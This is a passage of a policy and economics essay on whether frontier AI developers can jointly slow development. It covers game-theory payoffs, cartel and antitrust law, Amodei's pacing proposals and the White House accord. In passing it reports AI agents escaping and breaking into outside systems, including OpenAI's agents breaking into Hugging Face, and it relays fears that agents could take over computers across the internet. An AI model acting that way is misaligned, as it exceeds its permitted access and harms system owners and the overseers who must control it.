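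A company's position in the race fits this record better than its size does. The firms that held back, Anthropic and OpenAI, had some of the strongest models in the world. xAI, DeepSeek and Meta were all trying to catch up when they made the releases described above. Fudenberg and Koh's model similarly predicts that a leader can wait while a follower always races. However, a follower can't withhold a dangerously capable model if it doesn't have one. DeepSeek had not yet faced the problem that Mythos and Astra posed, so the leaders' restraint may only reflect what they had built.

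Charters fit the ranking about equally well, since the two companies with a public mission in their charters took the first two places in the index. If the ranking were random, a given pair out of nine would take those places one time in 36. But with five explanations to try, each with the same odds, the chance that at least one would fit this well by luck is about 13 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI also have much else in common, including leading models, no older business and founders who worried publicly about AI before they had anything to sell. A ranking of nine companies can't separate the effects of these traits from the effect of a charter. There is also no public evidence that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's safety committee ordered any of the delays, and the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra came from researchers.

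Leadership is a weak explanation for these companies' choices because it can be made to fit almost any choice after the fact. Zuckerberg and Musk, who both control their companies, both seem to have pushed for looser restrictions. But Zuckerberg was still in charge when Meta moved up the index, and Altman led OpenAI both when it reportedly rushed its testing in 2025 and when it paused in 2026.

Comparing OpenAI with its earlier self avoids some of the differences between firms. Between those two dates, its models became much more capable and broke into other people's systems. Its legal structure also changed, and the attorneys general set conditions on safety. Any of these changes could explain why it acted differently, but the break-ins are the most likely explanation because each pause came soon after an escape. Anthropic and Google also had break-ins in 2026 and did not announce a comparable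 pause, so an accident may slow one company without slowing others.

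## Agreements between competitors to slow down

A developer that pauses after an accident may lose customers to one that keeps going. If all the leading developers paused together, none would lose customers to the others. But they would also be agreeing, as cartels do, to release fewer products or to release them later.

### Two reasons for the same bargain

Suppose two firms share a market worth 100. They split it equally if both race or both slow down, but a firm that races alone takes 80. A disaster would leave both with nothing. Its probability is 50 percent if both race, 30 percent if one does and 10 percent if neither does. The table gives the expected payoffs, with firm A's first.

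| | Firm B slows | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A slows** | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| **Firm A races** | 56, 14 | 25, 25 |

Each firm does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 25 each, although they would get 45 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July.

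Now suppose that the technology is harmless. Racing costs a firm 25 in research, slowing costs it 5, and a firm that races alone takes 81 of the 100. The payoffs are the same as before, so the firms want the same agreement, but only to save the money they would have spent taking each other's customers.

If the technology is harmless, the firms might gain 40 between them from joint slowing, while everyone else loses 60 because better products arrive later. If it is dangerous and outsiders would lose 500 in a disaster, cutting the probability by 40 percentage points saves them 200, so they come out 140 ahead after subtracting the 60 lost to delay. With that reduction in risk, outsiders gain overall whenever they would lose more than 150 in a disaster. The firms would be equally keen to slow down in both cases, so an outsider has to estimate the danger to tell a safety measure from a cartel.

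The agreement could also keep new firms out. If it required audits that cost each firm 12, the two leaders would still get 33 instead of 25, but a start-up that had expected to earn 10 would not enter the market.

Each leader could also gain 11 by promising to slow down and then racing in secret. A cheat would get 56 if undetected, but only 25 if its rival found out and started racing too. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 35 percent. The agreement needs inspectors, but they don't have to catch every violation. One firm's binding commitment can also slow a rival, as in the race models, but it usually achieves less than joint restraint.

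### Amodei's three steps

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including senior executives, published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

In mid-September Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers had to start slowing down, for two reasons. AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed three steps:

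1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step provides inspectors but does not slow anything down. Amodei left the slowdown to the second step, parts of which he called "legally challenging" without government support. He did not want training to stop, but thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

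The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Altman had already said in July that the industry might have to pace itself, so he was not just being polite. But a firm in the table has reason to praise a joint slowdown even if it plans to cheat.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced development. He wrote that Anthropic had begun to follow the framework voluntarily, including by working with embedded evaluators. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and developers to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they comply with the new law.

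In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees about the states and liability but considers even Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that a leading company with good practices will shame or tempt others into copying them, though he admits that such a company also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes this but thinks it works less well.

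### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia at the meeting. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

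Outside audits could make cheating easier to detect, but these measures don't require anyone to slow down. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) says a court might put a joint pause by AI labs in that category.

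A company that pauses on its own runs little antitrust risk because it has agreed to nothing, while competitors that sign a promise to stop run the most. Competitors could instead each hire the same auditor, who would order pauses when a model failed a test. Felstead thinks this is easier to defend than a signed promise, but one company's failed test could still halt another company's work. Inspections, notices to rivals and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that the companies agreed to it.

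Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. Felstead suggests that judges might be more lenient towards agreements meant to reduce catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

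Within days of Amodei's first essay, the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google of coordinating a slowdown. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the alleged slowdown could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need more evidence than executives' praise for the same essay, because such praise does not amount to an agreement.

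Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly covers agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. But in 1999 the Commission allowed washing machine makers to agree to stop selling their least efficient models. Customers could no longer buy some cheap machines, but the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits were worth more than seven times the extra cost.

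Under EU law, companies seeking such an exemption must show that their agreement brings real improvements, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. A joint delay for safety tests might qualify if the danger were well documented. An agreement among AI developers to meet a safety standard but not exceed it would look much more like the carmakers' agreement.

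### A proposed exemption

In July 2026 two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would shield from US antitrust law some agreements to limit the development, training or release of AI. It covers agreements meant to reduce certain dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

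The companies would have to notify the Justice Department before acting, but they would not need its approval. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. That would be difficult for firms that also saved a great deal of money by slowing down. Even if they proved it, a court could stop the agreement if the government showed it was likely to increase the dangers overall.

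The public would not see the companies' notices, so an excluded start-up would find it hard to learn what its larger competitors had agreed. The bill's explicit statement that it does not permit price-fixing or boycotts applies to the clause on sharing information but not to the clause on joint delays, where the protection against a cartel is the test of purpose. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists Google among the bill's supporters.

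*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence legislation. The administration was hostile to a broader one. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

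Official guidance could help without a new law, though it would not stop customers or states from suing. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them (Arnold & Porter, *Antitrust Agency Insights*, 2026). That summer, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, written by supporters of the bill who had advised its sponsors, reported that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security.

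Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan, but this often takes months. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption in November, and many wanted guidance or faster reviews. One preferred direct regulation of AI, and another warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

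### Whether a slowdown protects the leaders

The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business, a moat is whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. *Anthropic Armageddon*, in the right-leaning Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic can afford to comply with complicated rules but a start-up with ten employees cannot.

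Karpf makes the case more carefully. He believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but notes that it did not delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. In his view, Anthropic was winning the race, each of Amodei's proposals would benefit it, and it would revise any proposal that hindered it. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, they would soon apply for jobs at Anthropic, and if they earned the same, the money would probably come from people invested in the company. He argues that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

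One reply is that the rules would restrict the leaders most, but this depends on how the rules limit speed. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a competitor and both must work at half speed. The competitor will need a year to get where Anthropic is today, so the rule doubles Anthropic's lead in time. If the rule instead forbids anyone to pass a certain level of capability until safety research catches up, Anthropic has to wait at that level while the competitor closes the gap. Amodei's speed limit on AI that improves itself could work like this second rule, because it would restrict the most advanced developers first. But he also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is close to what his critics suspect.

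His November proposals fit Karpf's account less well, because a company that wanted only to protect its lead would have little reason to defend stricter state laws and its own liability for accidents.

Governments could set the limits instead of leaving them to the companies. If a statute required developers to stop at a certain threshold, obeying it would not be a conspiracy, so Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, though unlikely in the near term. In June, Amodei called for the government to be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The US government has already intervened in releases. According to Just Security, it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Companies would still lobby over the threshold,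 but a legislature can also hear from customers and start-ups, who would have no seat in a private negotiation.

### Firms outside the agreement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already share some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. SpaceX's AI business does not belong to it, and neither does any start-up. If the members agreed to slow down, a small American firm far behind them could ignore the agreement without adding much danger at first, and might win some of their customers. The firm would become a problem as it approached the level where the members had stopped. Unlike a private agreement, a statute could bind the firm without its consent.

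Developers that publish their models' weights, as DeepSeek did with R1, are harder to deal with because nobody can withdraw the copies and users can cheaply train away a model's refusals. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that such models were 4–7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6–10 months in 2025. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

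These leads limit how much an American agreement could delay AI development. A developer five months ahead can give up five months of progress before an outsider working at full speed catches up, whether it stops for five months or works at half speed for ten. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but the Americans would lose their lead if they delayed that long, unless the outsiders slowed down too.

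American measures might slow the outsiders somewhat even if they don't join an agreement. Distillation helps Chinese developers keep up, and a White House official said that Moonshot AI used it on Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Limiting the best American models to trusted customers would hinder distillation, but all the American developers would have to do it, because access to any one of several similar models might be enough. Amodei also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. If such measures cut the outsiders to three-quarters of full speed, the Americans could work at half speed for 20 months before losing a five-month lead. That would give them ten extra months for safety research.

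A longer delay would require China's cooperation, which is Amodei's third step. In his November essay, he welcomed White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use it to warn each other about an accident, but it would not reveal whether either country's developers had slowed down.
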